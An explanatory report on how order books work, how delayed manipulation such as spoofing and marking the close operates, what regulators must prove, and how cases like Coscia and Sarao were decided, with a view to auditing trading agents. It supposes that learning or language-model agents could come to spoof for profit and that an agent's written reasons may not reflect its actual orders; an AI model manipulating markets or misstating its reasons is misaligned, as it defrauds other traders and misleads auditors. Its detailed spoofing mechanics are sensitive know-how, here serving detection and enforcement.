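# Detecting intertemporal manipulation by autonomous trading agents

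## How order books, trading agents and delayed manipulation work

Intertemporal manipulation means trading or placing orders to distort a price or other people's beliefs in order to profit from a later trade. The first step usually costs money or puts it at risk. For example, a trader may buy shares at rising prices, or display an order that somebody might accept, and later gain from a position that benefits from the distorted price. Verhulst (2024) notes in *Market manipulation in a high-frequency context* that algorithms now account for most of the turnover in electronic markets. Some of them learn their tactics instead of following fixed rules. An auditor of such an algorithm has to recognise manipulation in its orders and find out whether it tends to manipulate.

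### The order book

More than half of the world's financial markets use an order book to match buyers with sellers, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). The book lists the unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. A trader who can wait submits a limit order, which states a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. The order rests in the book until another order matches it or its owner cancels it. The highest resting buy price is the best bid, the lowest resting sell price is the best offer (or ask), and the gap between them is the spread. A trader in a hurry submits a market order, which trades at once against the best resting orders on the other side and, if it is big enough, trades at several price levels.

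Market makers are traders who keep limit orders on both sides of the book and hope to earn part of the spread. They risk building up a position they do not want and trading with someone who knows more than they do. To limit these risks, they cancel and re-price their orders whenever conditions change, so a very large number of cancellations is normal for them.

Many of these markets trade derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, called the underlying. A futures contract fixes a price today for a later exchange, such as the sale of a thousand barrels of oil. Verhulst describes how farmers, manufacturers and investors use these contracts to protect themselves against price changes. An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy (a call) or sell (a put) the underlying at a fixed strike price. Exchanges also compute benchmark prices,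 such as the daily settlement price of a future, from activity in a short window, often near the close. These links between prices let a trader lose money on one position and make it back on another.

### Why trades and displayed orders both move prices

Gould and colleagues give the example of a small order book with a best bid of $1.50 and a best offer of $1.53, so the mid-price, halfway between them, is $1.515. If a buyer immediately buys three units, this uses up the cheapest offers, raising the best offer to $1.54 and the mid-price to $1.52. If the buyer instead posts a limit order for three units at $1.51, the best bid rises to that price and the mid-price also rises to $1.52, even though the buyer has not bought anything.

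That is only the mechanical part. Other traders then react, and the total change in price that a trade or displayed order causes is its price impact. For a large order that a trader splits into many pieces, the usual estimate is the square-root law,

$$I = Y\,\sigma\,\sqrt{Q/V},$$

where $I$ is the average price move, $\sigma$ the daily volatility, $Q$ the quantity traded, $V$ the day's total volume and $Y$ a constant of order one. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) recovers the square root from the full order feed for Apple's shares, with $Y$ near 0.7, or about half that after a correction for the way the study pieces large orders together from anonymous data. Taking 0.7 and a daily volatility of 2%, buying 1% of the day's volume lifts the price by roughly 0.14%, and buying four times as much only doubles the effect. Theorists do not agree on why the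 law holds. But *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) puts the part that matters for manipulation bluntly: prices move because people trade, whatever their reason for trading.

Displayed orders can affect prices even before they trade. *The price impact of order book events* (2009) finds that limit orders move prices much as market orders do, though somewhat less, and that cancelling a buy order removes upward pressure. This is partly because traders use the book to forecast prices. A popular signal is the imbalance, which is the buy quantity minus the sell quantity, divided by their sum. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) notes that many studies use it to predict the next price move. If 50 lots rest on each side, the imbalance is zero. Adding 261 lots of sell orders lowers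 it to −0.72 without any trade.

Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated a market in which traders learn from such signals. These traders estimate the chance that an order at each price will trade by counting recent successes and failures, then pick the price with the best expected gain. The researchers added an agent that keeps a buy order for 200 units one tick (the smallest price step) below the best bid, in a book that otherwise averaged 12 units a side when 28 traders took part. The order never trades, because the agent withdraws and replaces it whenever the best bid changes. The mass of unfilled bids makes a bid at that price or lower look unlikely to succeed, so learning buyers bid higher and the price climbs. Traders who ignore the book do not react. Wang and colleagues also found that learning from the book, the habit this false order exploits,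 generally made prices more accurate and traders better off.

### The set-up leg and the payoff leg

Every delayed manipulation scheme has a set-up leg, the earlier trades or orders that move the market, and a payoff leg, the later or related position that gains from the move. The two legs may be milliseconds or weeks apart. Viewed separately, the set-up leg can look like a poorly executed purchase and the payoff leg like a lucky sale.

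The schemes can be sorted by what moves the price and by where the trader takes the gain. The descriptions below largely follow the list of manipulative practices in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016).

| Scheme | What moves the price | Where the gain arises |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing and layering | Displayed orders | Usually the same product |
| Pump-and-dump | Real purchases, misleading news, or both | Same product |
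| Momentum ignition | Orders or real trades that set others off | Same or related product |
| Marking the close | Mostly real trades near the reference time | Anything priced off the benchmark |
| Moving an underlying past a strike price | Real trades | Options on that underlying |

Spoofing is placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it is filled, and layering is spoofing with several orders at different prices on one side of the book. In a pump-and-dump, the trader builds a holding, buys more or spreads false good news to attract buyers, and then sells to them. In momentum ignition, the trader starts a price move with a burst of orders or trades, waits for trend-following traders to extend it, and then opens or closes a position at the resulting price.

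Marking the close means trading or placing orders near the end of a session to move the closing or settlement price. The orders do not always have to be filled. The Commission's list includes large orders that a trader enters a few minutes before an auction sets the price and cancels seconds before the book freezes.

The options case shows most plainly why a loss can be worth taking. Suppose a trader holds calls on 500,000 shares with a strike price of $50, and the shares stand at $49.90 shortly before expiry, so the calls are about to expire worthless. The trader buys 100,000 shares at an average of $50.10, which pushes the price to $50.30 when the payoff is set. The calls pay 30 cents a share, or $150,000. If the price then falls and the trader sells the shares at an average of $49.90, the share account shows a loss of $20,000. An auditor who sees only that account would see what looks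 like an ordinary trading loss.

A manipulator's payoff can also come from something other than a trade. The European Commission's April 2026 *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2026) says supervisors may consider people who hold no large position but could still gain from a price change, for example through a margin call (a demand for more collateral) or the terms of a loan. It also says manipulation can last for less or more than a day or a trading session, particularly in thinly traded products and where algorithms do the trading. These changes took effect on 5 August 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ* (2026).

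### A spoof that lasted six-tenths of a second

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a real example in its *Final Notice* (2013) on Michael Coscia, an American commodities trader who had designed a program to trade oil futures. At the start of the example, the best bid for Brent crude was $115.86 a barrel and the best offer was $115.88.

| Milliseconds | Event | Lots | Price ($) |
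|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Program enters a buy order | 17 | 115.86 |
| 23–231 | Program enters three sell orders | 122, 85, 54 | 115.89, 115.88, 115.87 |
| 232–234 | Buy order fills | 17 | 115.86 |
| 257–265 | Program cancels all three sell orders | 261 | |
| 294 | Program enters a sell order | 17 | 115.88 |
| 316–550 | Program enters three buy orders | 99, 88, 122 | 115.82, 115.83, 115.86 |
| 579 | Sell order fills | 17 | 115.88 |
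| 593–609 | Program cancels all three buy orders | 309 | |

The 261 lots on the sell side made supply look heavy, and sellers who might have held out for $115.88 accepted $115.86. The program then used large buy orders to make demand look heavy and sold at $115.88. The gain of two cents a barrel on 17 lots of 1,000 barrels each came to $340. Together, the purchase and sale form a round trip, a series of trades that starts and ends with no position. The FCA labels the purchase "Leg One" and the sale "Leg Two"; each half contains its own set-up leg (the large orders) and payoff leg (the 17-lot trade).

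Suppose a market maker has exactly the same orders in the book: a bid for 17 lots and offers for 261 lots at three prices. A seller takes the bid. Twenty milliseconds later, a news feed reports an explosion at a pipeline. The oil price is about to rise, so the offers are now too cheap. Faster traders will take them unless the market maker withdraws them, so it cancels all three. These messages match the first half of the table exactly.

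It is also permissible. *Disruptive Practices Prohibited* (2026), from the American exchange operator CME Group, says that a trader who enters an order meaning to trade, and cancels it after perceiving a change in circumstances, breaks no rule against disruptive trading. Market makers may quote unequal quantities on the two sides. Traders may also queue orders at several price levels and cancel them as the market moves, provided nothing else points to a disruptive or misleading purpose. No minimum time in the book makes an order safe from suspicion. The two sequences differ in what the trader meant to do when entering the large orders.

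Outside evidence helps a little. A market maker who has just bought 17 lots ordinarily has more reason to sell than before, so withdrawing every offer at that moment needs an explanation. The pipeline news could explain it, but so could a price change in a related contract, which would not make the headlines. A single episode of this kind is therefore seldom enough to establish manipulation or rule it out, and CME Group lists a participant's historical pattern of activity, and activity in related markets, among the factors it may consider.

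### Three types of trading agent

A trading agent is a program that selects and sends orders without a person approving each one. In the simplest type, a programmer writes the rules. Coscia's program sent its sequence of orders once the best prices had held still for a set time, the spread was wide enough and the displayed quantities were within certain limits. *In the Matter of Panther Energy Trading LLC and Michael J. Coscia* (2013), from the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), describes the same design on American exchanges. Once the small order filled, the program cancelled the large ones and started again on the opposite side. Anyone with the source code can read such a plan. The agent pursues no goal of its own, and a person wrote its rules to produce the later gain.

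Reinforcement learning works differently. It is training in which an agent tries actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each step, for instance the change over the last second in the value of its cash and holdings. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to an end point, often a single trading session; a session of six and a half hours contains 23,400 one-second steps. The objective is the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible, typically the expected sum of the rewards over an episode,

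$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The designer writes the reward and the training procedure, and the tactics come out of trial and error. No line of code says "place large orders and cancel them", even if the trained agent does so every morning.

A language-model agent is built around a model trained on text, which its operator connects to market data, news and a tool for sending orders. Its objective is usually a written instruction, such as "make as much as you can by the close and stay within the position limits". The agent may receive no numerical reward while it trades, although rewards may well have shaped the model in training. An episode is one run of the task, and notes saved from one run can carry a plan into the next. The model may also write out reasons for its orders,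 which an auditor can read, but those reasons may not be what determined the orders. Firms can combine types of agent, for example by having a language model write fixed rules that another program executes.

Scoring an agent only on the next second or the current session does not rule out delayed manipulation. The Brent round trip took 609 milliseconds, so thousands like it could fit in a single session. Even a one-step reward leaves the problem open. If the reward revalues the agent's holdings at the current market price, pushing that price up raises the reward immediately, and the firm's options desk might collect the real money a week later without the agent having looked ahead. The nominal horizon, the period over which the stated objective counts gains and losses, can also differ from the effective horizon, the longest delay between cost and gain that still changes what the agent does.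 This raises the questions of whether an agent instructed to do well over the next step or session can still prepare a later gain, and how anyone would know.

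## What a regulator has to prove

The laws against market manipulation mostly deal with the set-up leg. A regulator seldom has to show that the trader made a later gain, or that one was available. The payoff leg still matters a great deal in practice because it suggests why the trader placed the earlier orders, which is usually the hardest thing to prove. How much a regulator must prove about intent varies by country, product and charge. Intent-based rules depend on what the trader meant to do, while effect-based rules depend on how the orders affected, or were likely to affect, prices and other people's beliefs.

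### The American ban on spoofing

In the United States, the CFTC polices futures and most swaps (agreements to exchange one stream of payments for another), while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices shares and other securities. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 amended the Commodity Exchange Act to ban spoofing in the CFTC's markets. The amended law still defined spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer ..." in May 2026, according to the legal reference site CustomsMobile.

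The regulator has to prove that a person entered an order on a regulated exchange or swap platform and meant to cancel it before it traded. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*, the person must have had this intent when placing the order.

In guidance on the new spoofing ban, the CFTC (2013) declined to require an intent to manipulate prices. It also said that a single order can break the law if it is placed with the required intent. Some firms had asked for an exemption for any order that other traders could accept, however briefly. The CFTC did not grant one. Such an exemption would probably have left little of the ban, since other traders could accept nearly every displayed order. A partial fill is not an automatic defence. However, recklessness is not enough for spoofing, and good-faith cancellations are lawful, as they are under CME Group's rules.

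Firms told the CFTC that, to be sure of filling a hedge, traders sometimes enter a larger order than they need and then cancel the rest. The order alone does not show whether this is spoofing. Shortly after Michael Coscia's conviction, DeFrancesco's *Spoofing* described a conference at which Greg Wood of Deutsche Bank raised the opposite case. He asked whether it is deceitful to display 100 shares when you want to trade 1,000. This may mislead other traders about demand, but it does not meet the definition of spoofing, because the trader wants every displayed share to trade.

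The same part of the Act contains two other bans, which differ in the state of mind a regulator must prove. One prohibits buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest available bid, whatever the trader intended. The CFTC does not apply this ban where software automatically matches orders at the best price, so it rarely matters on an electronic order book.

The other ban covers "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading during the closing period, when an exchange determines a settlement price. It fits marking the close better than the spoofing ban does because it covers completed trades as well as cancelled orders. The CFTC defines recklessness as conduct so far from ordinary care that it is very difficult to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. Building a large position just before the period begins can also violate the ban if the trader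 intends to disrupt the close or recklessly disregards that risk. A large effect on the settlement price does not prove a violation by itself. The CFTC names some signs of an orderly market that an auditor can measure, such as a strong correlation between price changes and volume, and a normal relationship between the prices of a derivative and its underlying asset.

### Fraud and price manipulation in futures

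The CFTC's *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011) added two broader rules, 180.1 and 180.2. Both were still in force in July 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Prohibition Against Manipulation*.

To prove fraud under Rule 180.1, the regulator must show that a person intentionally or recklessly used, or tried to use, a manipulative or deceptive device in connection with a swap, a commodity sale or a futures contract. The regulator doesn't have to show that the price became artificial or that the person intended it to. The CFTC reads "in connection with" broadly and intends to apply the rule across markets as far as the law allows, which helps when the set-up leg is in one product and the payoff leg is in another.

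Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness should satisfy the intent requirement for manipulation. The law firm Clifford Chance argues that because the CFTC borrowed its wording from securities law, it must also apply the securities standard of intent, and that the agency relied on cases about deception to justify a lower standard for manipulation. The objection has some force, because the CFTC's own release quotes a 1976 Supreme Court opinion in which the word "manipulative" connotes "intentional or willful conduct". But the CFTC also cites a 1998 appeals court decision that allowed a securities manipulation claim to proceed on an allegation of reckless participation.

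Rule 180.2 covers price manipulation without fraud, and it is much harder to satisfy. The CFTC kept the four elements that earlier cases had established:

1. The accused had the ability to influence market prices.
2. The accused specifically intended to create a price or price trend that did not reflect legitimate supply and demand.
3. An artificial price existed.
4. The accused caused it.

Recklessness does not satisfy the second element. For an attempt, the regulator must prove only an intent to affect the price and an act that furthers it, though *Wilson*, described below, narrowed what counts as that intent.

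The third element, an artificial price, causes the most trouble. A price is artificial if something other than normal supply and demand has affected it, but a trader's own buying is ordinarily part of demand. The CFTC answered that artificiality sometimes follows from the conduct itself. Its example was a trader who deliberately paid more than the best offer, or sold for less than the best bid, to shift a settlement price that the exchange computed as an average of trades. CME Group complained that this reasoning merged two elements. An airline trade association had the opposite worry, that the CFTC was tying itself to a standard that had proved "remarkably difficult to enforce".

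Economists from the consulting firm Brattle Group proposed defining manipulation as trading abnormally to alter a price while intending to profit from other transactions at the altered price. This definition would have been useful for delayed schemes because it made the link between the two legs of the scheme part of the test. The CFTC rejected the proposal and said it would weigh all the facts and circumstances instead.

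### How the CFTC lost *Wilson*

In November 2013 the CFTC charged Donald Wilson and his trading firm, DRW, with manipulating a thinly traded future on interest rate swaps. The exchange could use unfilled bids near the close to set the daily settlement price. DRW already held a position that gained when that price rose, and its repeated bids in the settlement window moved the price in its favour. Aitan Goelman's *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove Up Manipulation* describes DRW's efforts to move the price as admitted and successful. Anyone who saw only the orders and the position would have suspected marking the close.

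DRW argued in its defence that the future's price had been too low. The future resembled an ordinary swap, but its holders settled gains and losses in cash every day. DRW's side received cash when interest rates rose, which it could invest at the higher rates, and paid out cash when rates fell, which it could borrow at the lower rates. That made the future worth more to its side than an otherwise identical swap without daily payments. DRW had noticed the difference and bid accordingly, as the National Law Review's *CFTC Decides Not to Appeal DRW Ruling* explains.

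In November 2018, Judge Richard Sullivan found that the CFTC had offered no evidence or explanation to show that the settlement prices were artificially high. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *District Court Issues Significant Decision on Market Manipulation Standard*, he rejected the argument that a price must be artificial if a trader structured bids to affect it. Under his ruling, a regulator has to show that the trader intended to create an artificial price, not just to move the price.

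The order record alone cannot show whether a trader's bids moved the settlement rate toward the contract's fair value or away from it. Suppose the contract settles at 3.00%, and a trader who profits from a higher rate bids 3.07% until the settlement rate rises to that level. The bids have brought the rate closer to fair value if the fair rate is 3.10%, but pushed it further away if the fair rate is 2.95%. Every message, timestamp and position could be identical in the two cases. To tell them apart, the regulator needs a valuation model and evidence of what the trader believed the contract was worth.

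The CFTC did not appeal. The decision comes from a trial court, so other judges need not follow it, and Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018) notes that its effect on Dodd-Frank's anti-manipulation provision remained unclear. A regulator facing similar conduct today could try Rule 180.1 or the closing-period ban, neither of which requires an artificial price. It would still have to explain what was deceptive or disorderly about a bid that the trader was happy to see accepted.

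### Purpose in American securities law

Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 applies to a series of transactions that creates actual or apparent active trading in a security, or raises or lowers its price. The text on govinfo, the US government's publications site, also requires that the person act "for the purpose of inducing" others to buy or sell.

A pump-and-dump fits this well because it depends on attracting buyers. The scheme with the expiring call options fits less well, because that trader only needed the price to pass the strike and didn't need anyone to follow.

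Section 10(b) of the same Act is broader. The SEC's main rule under it, in eCFR's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*, bans schemes to defraud, misleading statements of important facts, and practices that operate as a fraud in connection with buying or selling a security. The CFTC modelled its Rule 180.1 on the SEC's rule. Negligence is not enough, though courts have accepted some forms of recklessness. Unlike Rule 180.1, section 10(b) does not expressly cover attempts.

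Neither section mentions spoofing, but the SEC has used the securities laws against it. Dolgopolov (2021) quotes a 2015 speech in which the SEC's enforcement director said that traders in such cases sent orders they intended to cancel "in order to induce others" to trade at prices that did not represent actual supply and demand. The SEC thus has to connect the cancelled orders to deception or inducement, whereas in a futures case the CFTC only has to prove the intent to cancel.

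### Europe, where a misleading signal can suffice

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation, first defines manipulation by its effect. Under Article 12(1)(a), a trade, an order or any other behaviour is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It is also manipulation if it secures, or is likely to secure, a price at an abnormal or artificial level. This part of the article does not mention intent, and the word "likely" means the regulator need not show that anyone was misled.

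Article 12(1)(a) gives the trader a defence, but the trader must prove both that the reasons for the behaviour were legitimate and that it conformed to a market practice the regulator has formally accepted. This comes fairly close to what Senator Carl Levin wanted when the CFTC was writing Rule 180.1. He asked it to make traders prove that their conduct was not manipulative, but the CFTC left the burden with whoever brings the case.

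Other parts of Article 12 give examples, such as buying or selling at the close in a way likely to mislead investors who rely on closing prices. Another example is entering or cancelling orders, expressly including those from algorithms, in a way that hides genuine orders, overloads the book or creates a misleading signal, for instance by starting or worsening a trend. Only one listed example requires a later profit. It covers people who take a position, voice an opinion about it in the media without disclosing the conflict of interest, and then gain from the effect on the price.

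Intent can still matter under an effect-based rule. Whether an offer to sell 261 lots is a true signal depends on whether its owner would sell that many, so a tribunal may still want to know what the owner intended. But the regulator can argue from the order's likely effect on other traders and leave the owner to explain it.

Annex I to the European Union regulation lists indicators that regulators and firms must take into account. Seven of them concern misleading signals and artificial prices:

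- The orders or trades make up a significant share of the day's volume, especially if the price changes significantly.
- Someone with a significant existing position trades or places orders, and the price changes significantly.
- Trades leave the real ownership of the product unchanged.
- The trader reverses a position within a short period, in volumes that are significant for the day, and the price may change significantly.
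- Orders or trades cluster within a short time, and the resulting price change later reverses.
- Orders change the best prices or the visible order book, and their owner removes them before they trade.
- Orders or trades occur around the time of a reference or settlement price and affect it.

Two more concern deception. One is that the trader, or somebody linked to the trader, spreads false or misleading information before or after trading. The other is that they publish investment recommendations that are wrong, biased or influenced by their own interests.

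None of these indicators necessarily amounts to manipulation by itself. Coscia's large orders match the sixth indicator, but so do the honest market maker's cancelled offers. DRW's bids would have matched the second and the seventh. The European Commission likewise does not regard the practices on its longer list of examples as manipulation per se.

The British version of Article 12 kept this wording when the United Kingdom left the EU, apart from changes such as the names of trading venues. A British Act of 2023 provides for the repeal of the British regulation, but the repeal had not taken effect by the end of May 2024. The EU text remains in force, with amendments, in a consolidated version dated 5 June 2026.

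### India's mixture of intent and effect

The Securities and Exchange Board of India's (SEBI's) *Prohibition of manipulative, fraudulent and unfair trade practices* (2003) bans these practices in general terms, then lists specific conduct that it deems fraudulent. For listed conduct, SEBI has to prove that the conduct took place, including any knowledge the entry requires, but does not have to argue separately that it was fraudulent. A SEBI board paper recommends updating the list regularly as markets change.

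An amendment widened "dealing in securities" to include acts "knowingly designed to influence the decision of investors", according to Corporate Professionals' *Prohibition of Fraudulent and Unfair Trade Practices Regulations* (2019). This matters for displayed orders because a person need not have traded. However, the word "knowingly" makes the person's state of mind relevant again, so India's rules fall somewhere between the American and European approaches. SEBI last amended the regulations on 5 December 2025.

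### Standards of proof

A regulator must also prove each element, to a standard that depends on the proceeding. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt. Spoofing in American futures is both a criminal and a civil offence, so the same orders can be judged by either the criminal or the civil standard.

In civil cases, the CFTC and SEC must show that each element is more likely true than not. This standard is called the balance of probabilities, or the preponderance of the evidence in American law. Much the same standard applies to the FCA's civil market abuse cases and SEBI's final orders. In the EU, national law governs how authorities prove a case for an administrative fine.

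An interim order requires less proof than a final finding. To get a temporary ban on someone's trading from an American court, the CFTC generally has to show a prima facie case, meaning evidence that would establish a violation if nothing contradicted it, and a reasonable likelihood that the person will repeat the violation. SEBI can also act on a prima facie view. In July 2025 it barred the American trading firm Jane Street from India's securities market in an interim order, before making any final finding. An auditor should therefore not treat an interim order as proof that manipulation occurred.

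Even the balance of probabilities can be a hard standard to meet. Suppose that one trader in a thousand spoofs, and that on a given day a certain pattern appears in the records of 90% of spoofers and 1% of everyone else. A trader whose record contains the pattern still has only about an 8% chance of being a spoofer. A second day with the pattern would raise this to 89% if the two days were independent, but often they are not. A market maker whose normal quoting produces the pattern on Monday will probably produce it again on Tuesday. At the conference DeFrancesco attended, Gregg Berman, a former SEC official, said that most rapid cancellations turn out to be fine once regulators look at what else the trader was doing and why.

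Regulators can bring several charges at once in case one fails. In *CFTC v. Oystacher*, a civil case, the CFTC relied on both the spoofing ban and Rule 180.1.

Enforcement policy may be shifting more than the American tests. In October 2026 the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, promised a "grounded" approach to finance by AI agents and asked the industry for its views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. The same month, he discussed whether the rules that followed the 2008 crisis had gone "too far", according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. The spoofing ban and Rule 180.1 both date from that period. The CFTC could rewrite the rule, but only Congress can change the ban. Whether a program can have the intent these laws require is a separate problem.

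### What order data can and cannot show

In the table below, order data means every order, cancellation and trade in the relevant markets, with the participant's identity attached.

| Element | Where it applies | Can order data alone show it? | What else the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone placed an order and cancelled it | US spoofing ban | Yes | Nothing |
| Intent to cancel when placing the order | US spoofing ban | No, though a pattern may support it | Evidence of purpose, such as program code, messages or testimony |
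| Ability to influence the price | US price manipulation | Largely | Sometimes, facts about supply outside the exchange |
| Artificial price | US price manipulation; one branch of EU and UK Article 12 | Seldom | Usually an estimate of the fair price |
| Causation | US price manipulation | Partly | A check for news and other causes |
| Specific intent to create an artificial price | US price manipulation | No | Evidence of purpose, including what the trader thought the fair price was |
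| Recklessness | Rule 180.1; US closing-period ban | Partly, by showing how unusual the trading was | Evidence of what the trader knew or should have known |
| Purpose of inducing others to trade | Section 9(a)(2) | No, though it can show the trades and the price change | Evidence of purpose, including who stood to gain |
| Likely false or misleading signal | EU and UK Article 12 | Often | An answer to any legitimate reason the trader proves |
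| Act knowingly designed to influence investors | India | The act, but not the knowledge | Evidence of purpose |

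## Spoofing cases and the evidence that decided them

In most spoofing cases, the two sides agree that the trader placed and cancelled the orders but dispute what the trader intended when placing them. The cases below ended in convictions, guilty pleas, settlements, an acquittal and one collapsed prosecution, so they give a rough idea of which evidence persuades a court. American juries do not explain their verdicts, and a guilty plea or settlement does not show how a jury would have judged the evidence.

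### The program Michael Coscia ordered

In November 2015 a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia, whose Brent trades the FCA had described two years earlier. It was the first conviction at trial under the American spoofing ban. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction, and Judge Ripple's opinion in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) goes through the trial evidence in detail.

Coscia's trading began in August 2011 and lasted about ten weeks. His program used the same method in copper as in Brent oil. In one example, it sold five contracts at $3.2755 a pound, helped by large buy orders at three rising prices just below that, and then bought five at $3.2750, helped by offers for 184 contracts. The whole sequence took about two-thirds of a second. A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so the round trip earned $62.50. The program repeated the process tens of thousands of times, entered more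 than 450,000 large orders and made Coscia $1.4 million.

The government's witnesses included exchange employees, traders from other firms, Coscia's former programmer, an FBI agent and an expert, according to Histed, in *The Spoofing Statute Is Here To Stay*. Prosecutors charged Coscia only over his trading on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, but the jury also heard about his trading on the Intercontinental Exchange. The main figures were these:

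| Measure | Coscia | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders that traded, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% of his large orders |
| Small orders that traded, Intercontinental Exchange | About 52% | 0.5% of his large orders |
| Large orders that stayed in the book for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Average order size divided by average trade size | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other participants |

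Coscia's lawyers pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. Almost all of Coscia's large orders went unfilled, but that hardly sets him apart from other high-frequency traders. The difference between how often his small and large orders were filled is much harder to explain. John Redman, a compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange, testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate. Coscia used two sizes, and his small orders were about 100 times more likely to be filled than his large ones.

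A gap like this can have an innocent cause, because orders far from the best price seldom trade. But Coscia's large orders moved quickly towards the price of his small order, so distance explains less of the gap than it would if they had stayed far from the best price.

The programmer, Jeremiah Park, supplied the evidence of purpose. He testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act like a "decoy" and "pump" the market. Park took this to mean provoking a reaction from other algorithms. He designed the programs to cancel the large orders in three circumstances:

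- a set time had passed, usually measured in milliseconds;
- part of the large orders had traded;
- the small order had traded completely.

An auditor can work through these conditions without statistics. The program cancels the large orders if nobody trades before the timer runs out, or if the small order trades. If somebody starts to accept the large orders, the program cancels what is left, so it never leaves them in the book to trade in full.

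Coscia had already given his own account in a deposition to the CFTC. He said he had noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other, and had built a program around lopsided markets. When asked why the program protected only the large orders from trading, he said, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he added that this carried less risk, which he had thought was common sense. His lawyers argued that the orders were real, that anyone could trade against them, and that other traders had done so thousands of times.

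On appeal, Coscia argued that the law was too vague to distinguish him from other traders who cancel orders. Judge Ripple answered by comparing Coscia's orders with stop-loss orders, which sell once the price reaches a chosen level, and fill-or-kill orders, which are cancelled unless they trade in full immediately. Both kinds are meant to trade if certain events occur. The court held that Coscia, by contrast, intended from the start to cancel his large orders whatever happened.

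The court also said that legal orders are cancelled "only following a condition subsequent to placing the order". That alone is a poor test, because Coscia's program also waited for conditions before cancelling. A better test is which outcome the trader wants. Someone who sends a fill-or-kill order wants it to trade, whereas Coscia's three conditions cancelled orders to protect him from having them filled.

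For the same reason, Judge Ripple rejected Coscia's argument that an order cannot be fraudulent if others can accept it. He agreed with the prosecutors that Coscia "confuses illusory orders with an illusion of market movement". Other traders could accept Coscia's orders, but the orders still misled them about supply and demand.

The appeal judges had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and ask whether any rational jury could have convicted. They found the evidence sufficient as a whole but said that no single piece necessarily establishes spoofing, so it is unknown whether the fill rates would have been enough without Park's testimony. Several traders testified about their losses, from $480 in 400 milliseconds at Citadel to perhaps "low hundreds of thousands of dollars" at XTX Markets, but the court did not list those losses among the evidence of intent to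 cancel. Coscia was sentenced to three years in prison.

### Navinder Sarao and the programmer who worked for him

Navinder Sarao traded S&P 500 share index futures from London. American prosecutors accused him of helping to cause the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered much of the loss within about half an hour. He allegedly used an algorithm designed to spoof the market for stock index futures (Cleary Gottlieb, 2017).

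Sarao's program kept several large sell orders a few ticks above the best offer and re-priced them as the market moved so that they would not be filled. Prosecutors said that on the day of the crash these orders were worth between $170 million and $200 million, and that the program changed them more than 19,000 times before cancelling them. They also had his messages to software developers, including one asking for a function that would cancel an order if the market came close to it, much like the one Coscia requested from Park.

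Sarao fought extradition but lost, and in November 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud (fraud that uses electronic communications). He then cooperated with prosecutors, and in 2020 a judge decided not to send him back to prison. The spoofing charge did not depend on how much he contributed to the crash, which economists still dispute.

One of the developers was Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written a program for Sarao with a function that kept an order at the back of the queue. Exchanges commonly fill orders at the same price in the sequence they arrive, and an order loses its place if the trader increases its size. The function changed the order's size slightly when other orders joined the queue, so that those orders would trade first. Prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting Sarao's spoofing. He replied that he had built what a customer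 asked for and had not joined any scheme.

Sarao testified for the prosecution at Thakkar's trial in 2019. The judge nevertheless found too little evidence of an agreement to spoof and acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy before the jury could consider that charge. The jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case.

Park and Thakkar had both written code that helped a customer's orders avoid trading. Park's code counted heavily against Coscia, who had specified and used it. The case against Thakkar depended on what he himself knew, which his code did not establish. Park's program linked the large orders to the small order they were meant to help, so anyone reading it could see both the set-up leg and the payoff leg. Thakkar's function held an order at the back of a queue, which is only part of the set-up leg, so a reader would need to know what else the customer was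 trading to recognise the purpose.

### The metals desks at JPMorgan and UBS

Prosecutors had no such program as evidence against traders who entered metals orders by hand. Their largest case concerned JPMorgan's precious metals desk, where Gregg Smith traded in New York and which Michael Nowak ran worldwide. According to the Department of Justice's *Former J.P. Morgan Traders Convicted of Fraud, Attempted Price Manipulation, and Spoofing*, the scheme involved thousands of unlawful trading sequences between 2008 and 2016.

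The trading pattern was much like Coscia's. At Smith and Nowak's 2022 trial in Chicago, former colleagues who had pleaded guilty testified about how the desk traded, and prosecutors matched their testimony with order records. The jury convicted both men of fraud, attempted price manipulation and spoofing, but acquitted them of racketeering conspiracy. A second jury convicted their former colleague Christopher Jordan of fraud later that year.

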